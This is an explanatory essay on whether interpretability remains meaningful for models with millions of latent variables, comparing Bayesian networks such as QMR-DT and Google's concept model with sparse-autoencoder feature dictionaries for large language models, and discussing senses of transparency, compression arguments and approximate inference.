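# Is interpretability meaningful for models with millions of latent variables? Bayesian and neural-network approaches compared

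## What is a latent variable, and where does the question come from?

Interpretability is the effort to find out, in terms a person can follow, how a statistical or machine-learning model gets from its input to its output. Much of that process involves latent variables, which are quantities that the model infers or computes but nobody observes directly. Models with a few named latent variables are reputed to be transparent, while neural networks, the technology behind current AI systems, are reputed to be opaque. Both kinds of model now exist with more than a million latent variables, and at that size it is not obvious that either deserves its reputation, or that a person could still understand the model.

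The standard example of a latent variable is a burglary. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give this example in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, a chapter of their AI textbook, and credit it to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A homeowner has a new alarm that detects burglaries fairly reliably but also responds to minor earthquakes. Two neighbours, John and Mary, have promised to call the homeowner at work if they hear it. The burglary, the earthquake and the alarm are all latent because the homeowner observes only the phone calls.

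Suppose the homeowner can hear the alarm directly and wants to infer whether there is a burglar, which is the latent variable. In this invented example, burglars come on 10 of every 10,000 days. The alarm goes off on 9 of those 10 days and on 20 days without a burglar, so it goes off on 29 days in total. Hearing it therefore raises the probability of a burglary from 0.1% to 9/29, or about 31%. The 31% is a posterior, which is the probability of a latent variable's value given what someone has observed.

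A Bayesian network is a way of writing down such a story for many variables at once. It is a directed graph in which each node is a random variable and each variable's probability depends only on its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing to it. Here Burglary and Earthquake point to Alarm, and Alarm points to the two calls. The probability of any complete state of affairs is then a product with one factor for each node:

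P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

In lecture slides for a course at Vanderbilt University, Fisher (2019) lists the probabilities that the alarm network needs: one each for Burglary and Earthquake, four for Alarm (one for each combination of its two causes), and two for each neighbour. That makes ten, whereas a full table of all combinations of the five yes-or-no variables would need 31. For 30 such variables with at most five parents each, Fisher gives 960 numbers, compared with more than a billion for the full table. Fisher also notes that the graph omits the state of the alarm's battery. Its effect is included in the ten probabilities, along with the effects of everything else left out of the network.

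A neural network has no such story. It passes an input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron is one hidden unit in a layer, and its activation is the number it takes for a given input. Activations count as latent because no dataset contains them, but anyone with a copy of the network can read them exactly. It is harder to say what they mean, so researchers look for features, which are directions or units in a layer's activations that they propose as meaningful variables. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The Bayesian tradition starts from the opposite difficulty, since in the alarm network the meaning of "Burglary" is settled but its value is uncertain.

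### Three different counts

"How many variables does the model have?" can mean three different things, and much of the confusion about model size comes from mixing them up. It can mean the number of parameters, which training or an expert fixes once. It can mean the number of latent variables that all inputs share, such as a list of diseases, topics or features. Or it can mean the number of latent values the model computes for each new input.

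QMR-DT, a network for medical diagnosis, shows the difference between the three. *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 1990) describes a version with 534 diseases, 4,040 manifestations such as symptoms, and 40,740 arcs between them. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (Jaakkola and Jordan, 1999) gives a formula for the model that needs one number for each arc (how likely the disease is to produce the finding on its own), one for each finding (how likely it is to arise from some other cause) and one for each disease (how common it is). With the 1990 figures, that makes 45,314 parameters. The shared latent variables are the 534 diseases, which are the same for every patient. The model computes 534 new probabilities for each patient, so a thousand patients require 534,000 probabilities but no additional parameters.

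A model with more variables does not always have more parameters. In bnlearn's *Bayesian Network Repository*, a collection of standard test networks, DIABETES has 413 nodes and 429,409 parameters, while PIGS has 441 nodes and only 5,618 parameters. The repository classes networks with more than 1,000 nodes as "massive". The gap between the number of variables and the number of parameters is even wider for neural networks. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. With F features and a layer D numbers wide, the design that Templeton and colleagues use has 2FD + F + D parameters. For 34 million features and an illustrative width of only 1,000 (Anthropic does not publish the real width), that would be about 67 billion parameters.

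*Method and apparatus for characterizing documents based on clusters of related words* (Harik and Shazeer, 2014), a Google patent, shows how fast the third count can grow. It describes a Bayesian network that explains the words people type into a search engine by the concepts behind them. Harik and Shazeer assume 5 million concepts, 1 million words and compounds, and 5 billion search sessions to learn from. Each session gets its own copy of every node, which they call a local node, for a total of 30 million billion. The patent also shows that the same quantity can be a latent variable at one stage and a parameter at another. Link weights are unknown during training, so the design adds a "global node" for each possible link to represent the uncertainty about its weight. At this stage, the weight is a latent variable shared by all sessions. Once training has settled on a best value and the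 system stores it, the weight works as a parameter.

For any one input, most latent variables have values at or near zero. For a session containing only the word "office", one of Harik and Shazeer's models evaluated 12 of its more than one million clusters. In the dictionary of 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 are active on an average token (a word or piece of a word). Explaining one output is therefore a much smaller task than describing everything the model could represent.

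### Muehlhauser's question

In August 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published MIRI's post *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. He described a view he took to be common, though not a consensus. On this view, testing a system from the outside gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, and being able to inspect the inside gives people more ways to verify this. Unfortunately, many of the most capable methods are among the hardest to inspect. He quotes Nusser, who wrote in 2009 that experts in safety-related fields distrust neural networks even when these are very accurate on the available data, because nobody can prove that they will do well on all possible inputs.

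Machine learning researchers commonly consider Bayesian networks easier to understand than neural networks. Muehlhauser cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that it may be nearly impossible to understand why a complicated neural network made a judgment. They added that programmers can see far more by inspecting a Bayesian network or a decision tree, where an auditor may be able to find the reason for a judgment. Muehlhauser noted in a footnote that this holds only up to a point, because a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no intuitive human concept is not necessarily any clearer than a large neural network.

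The footnote gives two conditions, many nodes and no intuitive meanings, and the second seems to matter more. QMR-DT has thousands of nodes, but a doctor can read the name of each.

The evidence for the common view is also lopsided, because the complaint about neural networks is mainly about parameters, while the case for Bayesian networks is usually about nodes. Rodvold in 1999 and Kurd in 2005, whom Muehlhauser cites on the opacity of neural networks, complain mainly that an observer can learn very little from the weights and links. Nobody would learn much from QMR-DT's 45,314 parameters either if they came as a bare list. They are easier to understand because each belongs to a named disease, a named finding or a link between the two. A fair comparison would set nodes beside neurons or features, but in 2013 there were no feature dictionaries for large language models.

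Muehlhauser closed with open questions, the first about scale. A logic-based system with 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he asked whether this would still hold with 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. He noted that one can at least ask the Bayesian network "what it believes about X", which is not always possible with the rules. He then asked whether a model's type predicts its transparency at all. Logic and Bayesian networks can in principle express the same probabilistic model of the world, and if so, the type alone cannot determine how readable the result is. Finally, he asked how much transparency depends on the system itself and how much on the interface people use to inspect it. As an example of how much interfaces can matter, he recalled that US forces shot down Iran Air Flight 655 partly because the display of a warship's missile system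 was unclear.

He invited discussion in a companion post on the forum LessWrong, *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, and the replies focused on a weakness in the remark about asking what a network believes. One reader objected that this assumes the network has a node that means exactly X, that we know which node it is, and that we know how we know. Another answered that a Bayesian network supports many queries that correspond to no single node, such as the probability of A given B.

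The answer is correct, and it applies more widely than it may seem to. With a text model, someone can ask how likely the word "restaurants" is in a search that contains "palo alto" without knowing what any of the clusters stands for, because the words are observed. But the answer doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the network has a variable for, say, fraud, and which one it is, so the first reader's objection still holds in that case.

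A different reader doubted that readable internals help a security review at all, because reviewers infer what each part of a program is for from its name and then stop checking whether it also does something else. This remark was about source code, but reviewers can make the same mistake with a cluster or feature that has a plausible label.

### How large the models are

A model with hundreds of nodes was already fairly small in 2013. The patent with the 5-million-concept calculation continues an application that Google filed in 2003, and a screenshot among Harik and Shazeer's drawings is headed "Model of 1378939 clusters". The University of Houston's *Computer Science Seminar* (2016), a talk announcement, describes a Google system called Rephil as "a giant Bayesian network with concepts as nodes", used throughout the company. Feature dictionaries reached millions of features in 2024, when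 Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained one on OpenAI's GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024), around the same time as Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Model | Size | Who or what defined the variables | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar alarm, textbook example | 5 nodes | the author of the example | Fisher |
| QMR-DT, medical diagnosis, about 1990 | 534 diseases and 4,040 manifestations | medical researchers | Heckerman and Horvitz |
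| Google's model of search text | 1,378,939 clusters | a learning algorithm | Harik and Shazeer |
| Feature dictionary for GPT-4 | 16 million features | a learning algorithm | Gao and colleagues |
| Feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 features | a learning algorithm | Templeton and colleagues |

The last two sizes are for dictionaries that each cover a single layer of a language model, not the whole network. About 65% of the features in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary and 7% of those in the GPT-4 dictionary are also dead, meaning that they never became active over ten million tokens. That leaves roughly 12 million working features in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which is the larger by total size, and 15 million in the GPT-4 dictionary.

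The models in the table differ in more than size. People chose the variables in the first two models and knew what each one meant before the model made any inference. An algorithm found the 1.4 million clusters in the Google model, and the system could name them only afterwards, by joining a few of each cluster's most prominent words (one is "jobs job employment in job-search careers"). So if the Google model is harder to understand than QMR-DT, the cause could be its size or the lack of meanings fixed in advance, and we can't tell which from this comparison. The boundary between Bayesian and neural models is one row lower, between the clusters and the feature dictionaries. When Muehlhauser wondered if a model's type predicts its transparency, he was asking whether anything important changes at that boundary.

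At ten seconds per label, one person would need almost two working years to read the labels for the 1.4 million clusters and about 47 for the 34 million features, so reading everything is close to hopeless. The first question is therefore whether understanding a model of this size is a coherent goal, and in what sense of "understanding". The second is what a person can learn from the posteriors of a very large Bayesian network or from a dictionary of features, and how well anyone has checked the answers.

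## Which kinds of transparency are still possible with millions of variables?

Whether anyone can understand a model with a million variables depends on what understanding it would involve. A linear model is a good test case, because it is about as simple as a model of that size can be. It multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results:

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

A spam filter of this kind might have a million coefficients, one for each word or phrase that an email could contain. It counts how often each one occurs, computes y and blocks the email if y is above a threshold. The inputs are ordinary words, so there are no hidden variables to interpret. They also never interact, since each "prize" adds the same amount to the score whatever else the email contains. If people still find this filter hard to understand, the cause must be its size.

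### Testing six senses of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguishes three senses in which people call a model transparent. The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three others in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, with scientific software such as climate models in mind. The table applies all six to the spam filter.

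| Sense | Source | What a person must be able to do | Does it survive a million coefficients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Lipton | take in the whole model at once, or work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time | No |
| Decomposability | Lipton | explain every input, parameter and calculation intuitively | Yes, if the inputs have meanings |
| Algorithmic transparency | Lipton | understand the training method, for example by proving that it reaches a unique solution | Yes, with enough data or a suitable penalty |
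| Functional transparency | Creel | know the rules by which the whole system turns inputs into outputs | Yes |
| Structural transparency | Creel | know how the program's code carries out those rules | Yes |
| Run transparency | Creel | know what happened in one particular run, including the data and hardware | Yes |

Simulatability is the only kind of transparency that size alone rules out. At ten seconds per term, a person would need about 1.4 working years to work through a million terms by hand. Lipton admits that "reasonable time" is subjective, but human capacities are limited enough that estimates of it can differ by only a few orders of magnitude. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently interpretable, because a large enough linear model, rule list or decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

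However, a large model can require little work for a single prediction. Lipton's example is a decision tree, which may have a huge number of branches but follows only one for each input. The spam filter is similar, because words that don't appear in an email contribute nothing to its score. An email with 200 different words and phrases needs 200 terms, which take about 33 minutes at the same speed. So a person could check one classification by hand without being able to understand the whole filter.

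Creel objects that following one case through a system is not the same as understanding the system. Otherwise a program would count as transparent if someone could trace the one input that immediately produces an error message. The objection matters little for the spam filter, which computes the same kind of sum for every email, with each word contributing its coefficient times its count. It matters more for neural networks. Creel notes that someone with the weights of a small network could trace every neuron's response to an image and still not know why the network classified it correctly, or how much each neuron contributed.

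Decomposability is still possible with millions of variables, but the labels are less reliable than they seem. In Lipton's example, the coefficient that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A coefficient describes the effect of one input when all the others stay fixed, so in a model with a million inputs, how to interpret each label correctly depends on the other 999,999.

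A filter can lose algorithmic transparency when it has fewer training emails than coefficients, because infinitely many sets of coefficients can then fit the emails equally well. A suitable penalty on large coefficients makes the solution unique again, so the filter can remain algorithmically transparent at any size. Lipton finds no comparable guarantee for modern deep learning.

Creel's three senses of transparency are the least sensitive to model size. The filter's rule fits on one line however many coefficients it has, and anyone who knows the rule can draw conclusions about all emails, such as that deleting a given word always changes the score by the same amount. The code is a short loop, and a log of one run can list the words in order of their contribution. A deep network's general design also fits in a few lines, but people can conclude much less from it about what the trained network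 will do.

Researchers still use Lipton's categories. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared interpretable methods on 216 datasets and sorted the methods by these categories. They classed linear models as decomposable and decision trees as simulatable, but they limited the trees to six levels of questions, which allows at most 64 endpoints. Adding powers and products of the inputs to a linear model made it more accurate, but they judged that it then had too many terms to remain transparent.

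### Why one reader's limit is not everyone's

Checking whether a variable's label is right takes longer than reading it. At one minute per variable and 2,000 working hours a year, checking the 1.38 million clusters in Google's model would take about 11.5 person-years. Checking the 34 million features in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would take about 283 person-years, or about 100 without the dead features.

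The philosopher Paul Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if someone could slow it down and examine each step. Creel uses the same kind of reasoning to object that, for a long enough program, this would take more than a lifetime. The program would remain opaque in practice even if it were transparent in principle.

By these figures, one person could not cover everything, but 283 people could go through the larger dictionary in a year. Software can now label the variables, and someone interested in fraud can then search the labels for that word and read a few dozen entries instead of 34 million. A question about one case involves only the variables active in it. At a minute each, the 12 clusters that Google's model evaluated for the search "office" would take 12 minutes to read, and the features active on an average token in Claude 3 Sonnet would take less than five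 hours.

Similarly, nobody can memorise a phone book with a million numbers or shorten it much without losing some of them, but anyone can look up a number.

Splitting the variables among many readers doesn't make it feasible to check how the variables interact. A million variables form about 500 billion pairs, and reading them at a minute each would take more than four million person-years. Nobody has to read the pairs in the spam filter, because its variables have no joint effects. In a model whose variables do interact, a team could read every label correctly and still not know how the model works.

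### When every part has a label

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) proposes a test for "inherent explainability" that takes this problem into account. It defines an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and some purpose. A model is explainable if it has an explanation that is accurate, that its audience can understand and that achieves its purpose. The same model can therefore be explainable to a statistician but not to a patient.

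A model passes the test if someone can break it into parts and attach a note to each one. A note is a claim about what the part does, with evidence such as a mathematical derivation or an experiment that removes the part. If the notes cover every part, the explanation has full structural coverage. It also needs compositional coverage, meaning further notes that explain how the parts combine. For example, the notes on a medical model may show that one part computes a risk from age and another a risk from blood pressure, but not whether the model adds or multiplies the two risks.

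Merry and colleagues did this in full for PREDICT, a model that about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use to estimate a patient's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. They wrote one note for each of its 12 predictors, four for groups such as demographics and biomarkers, and one for how everything combines.

The paper's next example is a linear regression with 10,000 features. Structural coverage is easy, because each feature's note only has to give its coefficient. For compositional coverage, one could write that all 10,000 contributions add up, but this only restates that the model is linear. It doesn't show which features matter or why the model makes a particular prediction. A better explanation would first combine the features into groups, such as lab values and medications, and then explain how the groups combine. This works only if meaningful groups exist, and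 they may not for 10,000 automatically generated features.

Good groupings would make even a million coefficients manageable. If every group had ten members, there would be 100,000 groups of coefficients, 10,000 groups of those groups, and so on, for a total of 111,111 groups on six levels, each with its own note. Writing the notes would be a large project, but a reader would need only six of them to get from the top to any one coefficient. In the spam filter, though, words that seem to belong together may affect the score differently. "Miracle pill" might raise the score while "prescription" lowers it, so a note that medical words raise the score would be wrong about some of them.

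Merry and colleagues also argue that dense neural networks fail the test even when they are small. Their example has 37 nodes and 336 links. Each node connects to every node in the next layer, so the wiring doesn't show where one meaningful part ends and another begins. There are 2³³⁶ possible sets of links, or more than 10¹⁰¹, so searching them all is impossible. PREDICT passes with a comparable number of parts, which suggests that size is not the main obstacle.

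The argument about the search is weak, however, because the number of possibilities only rules out trying them all. There are far more ways to group 10,000 medical features than there are sets of links in this network, yet a doctor would quickly find sensible groups by looking at what the features mean. The test is also only a sufficient condition, as Merry and colleagues stress, so a model that fails it may still be explainable.

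### The argument from compression

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network by finding the neurons and circuits (groups of connected components) responsible for what it does. Some critics think that the whole project rests on a mistake. The best-known statement of this view is *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an essay on the website AI Frontiers.

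One argument is that modern AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of components affect one another through many weak links. Scientists rarely understand such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists, for example, don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere. People also cannot fully explain their own decisions, and a driver may not know why one parking space seemed better than the next.

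Hendrycks and Hiscott's main argument is about compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up less than a kilobyte, about a paragraph. The model is then about a billion times larger than the explanation. If such a short explanation captured what the model does, they reason, it should have been possible to build a far smaller model. An explanation that leaves things out will probably omit the unusual cases that no simple rule covers. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle these cases, which are often where the risks are.

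Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives a mathematical version. Rao measures how complex a model is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes exactly the same outputs. Any explanation significantly simpler than the model must give a different output for at least one input, because a simpler explanation that matched the model on every input would be a shorter program for it, which contradicts the definition. The theorem is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how many inputs the explanation gets wrong or whether those errors matter.

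Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the length of an explanation to how well the AI performs. They prove that four things cannot all hold: the environment is complex, the AI performs well, the explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful, in the sense that someone could compute the AI's output probabilities from it. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is:

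expected log-perplexity + length of the explanation ≥ expected complexity of the correct output, given the input

Log-perplexity is low when the AI gives high probability to correct outputs. The inequality holds because anyone with a faithful explanation can use the AI's probabilities to encode the correct output compactly. The explanation and the code together fully describe that output, so their combined length must be at least the length of its shortest description.

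This limit is quite weak for single answers. A recipe can always quote the answer, so the right-hand side of the inequality is never much larger than the length of a typical answer. For a chatbot that writes one-page answers, the inequality would allow a faithful explanation of about a page. A real explanation would presumably have to be much longer, but the inequality doesn't establish Hendrycks and Hiscott's gap between a terabyte and a kilobyte.

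Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes further and argues that the valuable abilities of large language models are the ones that readable rules cannot capture. If a set of such rules fully described a model, it would amount to an expert system, a kind of program popular in the 1980s that applies if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists. Expert systems are much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such set of rules exists. But this weakness has been shown only for the expert systems that people actually wrote. A set of many millions of rules that reproduced a language model would be as capable as the model, and it could still be far too long for anyone to take in.

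The compression argument also applies to models that hardly anyone calls opaque. At two bytes per coefficient, the spam filter takes up two megabytes, 2,000 times the kilobyte that a person can supposedly hold in mind. Even QMR-DT, the diagnostic network with named diseases, would need about 90 kilobytes for its 45,314 parameters. If a model had to fit into a paragraph to be understandable, both would fail. So the argument is convincing against simulatability, which the spam filter already lacked, but much weaker against the other five senses.

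The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. It applies to anyone who replaces a million parts with a few group descriptions, as the medical words example shows.

### What partial understanding gives up

The usual reply is that people seldom need to understand the whole model. Rao proves that an explanation can be much simpler if it has to be accurate only for some region of inputs. Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend explaining only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for the application. Cheng likewise accepts that local causal understanding is valuable and can reduce the most dangerous blind spots.

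LIME explains an individual prediction by fitting a small linear model to the large model's behaviour around that case. In Creel's medical example, it might show a doctor that a diagnosis of flu was mainly due to sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue. The diagnostic system never used such a list, so the explanation is less helpful to an engineer who needs to know how the system works inside. But it gives the doctor a rationale to judge, and Creel counts it as a partial form of functional transparency.

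People can also understand a model at a higher level than its individual parts. Scorzato, in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that understanding a model means knowing its assumptions, not following each step of its calculations. Computers carry out millions of operations that no expert could reproduce by hand to get predictions from the best physical theories, but a few equations determine them all. Similarly, the training data and the choice of features can fix the coefficients of a regression. One sentence could describe the spam filter's features, for instance "every word or phrase that occurs in at least five training emails". This tells people where the million numbers come from, though not what they are. Scorzato thinks this approach does not yet work for deep networks, because their behaviour may depend on details such as the initial weights,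 and nobody has found simple rules for which details matter.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also want people to understand AI models at some level. They favour representation engineering, a top-down approach in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and use these patterns to control the model. Their disagreement with mechanistic interpretability is therefore partly about which level to start from.

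They also say that it is only an assumption that AI reasoning consists of specific processes people can grasp, and researchers in the field largely agree. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists among the field's working assumptions that a network's circuits implement algorithms people can understand at some level of description. There is evidence for this in small cases. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) cites circuits found for narrow tasks, such as working out which person in a sentence receives something. But it describes a substantial gap between explaining a behaviour in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and explaining planning or deception in the most advanced systems.

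The quality of a partial explanation is still hard to measure. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes reducing description length, so that one explanation can be better than another even if both are too long to memorise. It acknowledges that standard complexity measures are poor models of human readers, because they assume unlimited computing power. A person may find a very short program impossible to follow but a long alphabetical list easy to use.

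Accepting this reply also means conceding that an explanation of part of a model cannot show that nothing important happens in the rest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that an analysis may find one real cause of a behaviour and miss others, and it describes a clear gap between such explanations and safety guarantees. Someone also has to decide in advance which parts matter. Partial methods sometimes reveal things that nobody was looking for, but they don't show how many more remain undiscovered. In another of Creel's examples, Google researchers generated images that a network classified as dumbbells and found that they included arms, perhaps because the network had never been trained on an image of a dumbbell without someone holding it.

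Partial understanding therefore does not provide the proof about all possible inputs that the safety experts in Muehlhauser's post found missing. For the spam filter, a computer could provide one kind of guarantee almost immediately, by checking all million coefficients to confirm that no word can add more than a given amount to the score each time it occurs. This check works because each word has the same effect in every email, whereas the effect of a variable inside a deep network generally varies with the input.

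## What can a user ask of a Bayesian model, and does that survive a million variables?

The variables in a Bayesian network interact too, so the effect of one can depend on the values of many others. But the network's designers choose the rules of interaction in advance. These rules let a user ask how probable something is, which evidence made it so probable and, under some conditions, what would happen if someone intervened.

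Murphy (2001), in *An introduction to graphical models*, illustrates this with four yes-or-no variables. When it is cloudy, rain is more likely and the sprinkler is less likely to be on. Rain and the sprinkler can both make the grass wet. The probability of any complete situation is a product of four factors:

P(cloudy, sprinkler, rain, wet) = P(cloudy) × P(sprinkler | cloudy) × P(rain | cloudy) × P(wet | sprinkler, rain)

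Each factor contains one variable and its parents, so a user can check the model piece by piece. The last factor, for example, is a small table with the probability of wet grass for each combination of rain and sprinkler. Clouds don't appear in it, because they affect the grass only through rain and the sprinkler. Adding a million variables elsewhere in the network wouldn't change this table.

Suppose the grass is wet. To find the probability that it rained, we add up the probabilities of all situations with rain and wet grass, and divide by the total for all situations with wet grass. With Murphy's numbers, the result is 0.4581/0.6471, or 71%. The probability of rain was 50% before anyone looked at the grass, so this evidence raised it by about 21 percentage points.

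Predicting the effect of an intervention takes more care than updating on an observation. If a user notices that the sprinkler is on, the probability of rain falls from 50% to 30%, because the sprinkler is on more often when the sky is clear. If the user turns it on, the probability of rain stays at 50%, because turning it on gives no information about the sky. To calculate the effect of turning it on, we delete the factor P(sprinkler | cloudy) and keep the other three.

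This only works if the arrows are causal. Lacave and Díez stress in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* that a link by itself expresses only a dependence between probabilities. It is causal if one variable influences the other through some mechanism. Predicting the effects of interventions also requires that changing one mechanism leaves the others intact. The arrow from clouds to rain could be reversed without changing any of the probabilities above, but the network would then wrongly predict that artificial rain makes clouds more likely.

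### When causes compete

The table for the wet grass has four rows because the grass has two parents. With 100 parents, it would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows. Large networks usually avoid this with the noisy-OR rule, which gives each active cause its own independent chance of producing the effect. The effect is absent only if every active cause fails to produce it:

P(effect absent) = (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₖ)

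Here k is the number of active causes, and q₁ is the probability that the first would produce the effect on its own. A node with 100 parents now needs only 100 numbers, and each has a simple meaning, such as "this disease produces this symptom 40% of the time".

Harik and Shazeer introduce Google's model of search text with a small network that has three words, "elephant", "grey" and "skies", and two clusters, which one could think of as elephants (C1) and the weather (C2). C1 is active with probability 0.1 and, when active, produces "grey" with probability 0.4. Suppose C2 has the same two probabilities, and that only C2 can produce "skies", which it does with probability 0.5 when active. Someone reading a text comes first to "grey", then to "skies". The table shows the joint probability of each combination of clusters and the words read so far.

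| Active clusters | Before reading | With "grey" | With "grey" and "skies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.01 | 0.0064 | 0.0032 |
| C1 only | 0.09 | 0.0360 | 0 |
| C2 only | 0.09 | 0.0360 | 0.0180 |
| Neither | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0.0784 | 0.0212 |

If both clusters are active, "grey" appears with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, which gives the 0.0064 in the first row. After "grey", the probability of C1 is (0.0064 + 0.0360)/0.0784, or about 0.54. Once "skies" appears too, it falls to 0.0032/0.0212, or about 0.15. Statisticians call this effect explaining away. "Skies" has no link to C1, but it shows that C2 is active, and C2 is enough to account for "grey".

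Explaining away is one of the main attractions of Bayesian networks, because people reason like this too. A doctor who finds one disease that accounts for a fever has less reason to suspect another. But it also means that a user can't tell how strongly a word supports a cluster by looking only at the links between them. In a network with a million clusters, that can depend on any other cluster that might have produced the same words.

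A list of separate probabilities also leaves out how the clusters are connected. After "grey", each cluster has a probability of 0.54, and at least one must be active, since something must have produced "grey". A user who saw only the two probabilities and assumed the clusters were independent would calculate a 21% chance that neither is active.

### Why large networks give approximate answers

The table above has four rows for two clusters. A similar table for QMR-DT, the medical network with 534 diseases in its 1990 version, would need 2⁵³⁴ rows, or more than 10¹⁶⁰.

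The noisy-OR rule offers a partial shortcut. The probability that a symptom is absent is a product with one factor for each disease, so a program can update each disease separately. The probability that a symptom is present is 1 minus such a product, so each present symptom doubles the number of terms when these expressions are multiplied out. Ten present symptoms require about a thousand terms and forty require about a trillion, so the difficulty depends mostly on how many symptoms the patient has.

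The number of variables generally matters less than how they are connected. If the graph has no loops, even ignoring the direction of the arrows, each node can pass a summary of its evidence to its neighbours, and the results are exact. This would be practical for a million nodes. With loops, exact methods have to treat groups of variables jointly, and Murphy notes that their running time grows exponentially with the size of the largest group. People therefore usually use approximations for large networks with many loops, such as drawing random combinations of values and giving more weight to those that fit the evidence.

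*Fast Variational Inference for Large-scale Internet Diagnosis*, by Platt, Kıcıman and Maltz, applies such a network to failed web requests at Microsoft. The goal was to infer the rates of about 10,000 possible faults from 100,000 requests in less than a second. A request can fail because of the web server, the user's browser or the network through which the user connects. The model combines these causes with the noisy-OR rule, and experts supplied the probability that each fault makes a request fail. To make inference fast enough, the researchers gave each fault's rate a separate probability distribution and adjusted the distributions to fit the data, which loses information about how the rates depend on one another. They also used only the average of each distribution to judge how well the rates fitted the data. They considered this reasonable because so much data should leave little uncertainty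 about each rate.

Such an approximation is hard to check because nobody can compute the exact answer. Platt and colleagues therefore generated 100,000 artificial requests from 2,000 faults whose rates they knew. The typical error was about 0.003 when the calculation took 38 seconds and about 0.03 when it took half a second. So a user may get a noticeably different answer from the same model depending on how long the computer runs.

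They then analysed two and a half hours of real traffic with an unusually high number of failures. Out of 18,848 possible faults, only two ever had an estimated rate above 0.1. Both were in autonomous systems, separately run parts of the internet, in the same city, and they occurred at about the same time. The authors suggested that the two systems might share a faulty router, or that an attack might have started in that city. They didn't establish which, and the model's prior treats fault rates as independent, so the estimates alone couldn't reveal a shared cause. The authors could form these hypotheses because they knew what the two variables stood for.

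This is a good result for a model of that size. Almost all of the 18,848 fault rates were low, so nobody needed to read them all, and engineers could tell where to look from the two that stood out.

Google's model uses a different approximation, loopy belief propagation, in which nodes pass messages as if the graph had no loops. Harik and Shazeer explain the risk with a conversation about the stock market. A tells B that the market will rise, B repeats this to C, and C tells A that someone else expects a rise. A becomes more confident, although the only evidence was A's own opinion. In a network with loops, a node's evidence can return to it in the same way and be counted again. Harik and Shazeer say the method usually works well, but they give an example of a small noisy-OR network in which a variable must be true, yet the method converges to a probability of about 0.6. A user who saw this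 would think the model was uncertain, when the uncertainty came entirely from the approximation.

### Explaining the answers to people

Even an exact probability can be puzzling. For example, it isn't obvious why the word "skies" should count against elephants. In their 2002 review, Lacave and Díez sort methods for explaining Bayesian networks by whether they explain the evidence, the model or the reasoning.

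To explain the evidence, a program looks for the most probable combination of values for the unobserved variables. After "grey", for instance, C1 alone and C2 alone are equally good explanations, each with a probability of about 46%. Some programs assign a value to every variable in the network, including those irrelevant to the user's question. With a million variables, the result would be too long to read unless the program listed only the active ones.

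Programs that explain the model usually draw its graph. Lacave and Díez note that the graph becomes harder to read as the network grows, so some programs let users replace a group of nodes with a single symbol. Other programs turn the probabilities into sentences, such as "Colds very commonly cause sneezing."

A program can explain its reasoning by measuring how much each piece of evidence changed the answer. One common measure is how many times more likely the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. The result can depend on the order of the evidence. In the elephant example, "grey" multiplies the odds of C1 by 10.6 if it comes first, but only by 1.6 if it comes after "skies". "Skies" leaves the odds of C1 unchanged if it comes first, but divides them by 6.6 if it comes second. Both orders give the same final probability, so even in a network with two clusters there is no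 single answer to how much a word mattered.

Other programs trace the paths through which evidence affected the answer. One of them, INSITE, could show which paths supported a conclusion and which conflicted with it, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of nodes and links.

Lacave and Díez concluded that no existing explanation method was satisfactory for end users. They also argued that Bayesian networks need explanations more than older rule-based expert systems do, because rules were meant to imitate how experts think and probability calculations are less familiar to people. This is hard to reconcile with Bayesian networks' reputation for transparency. Even when every node and link has a clear meaning, most users can still be unable to follow how a network reaches its conclusions.

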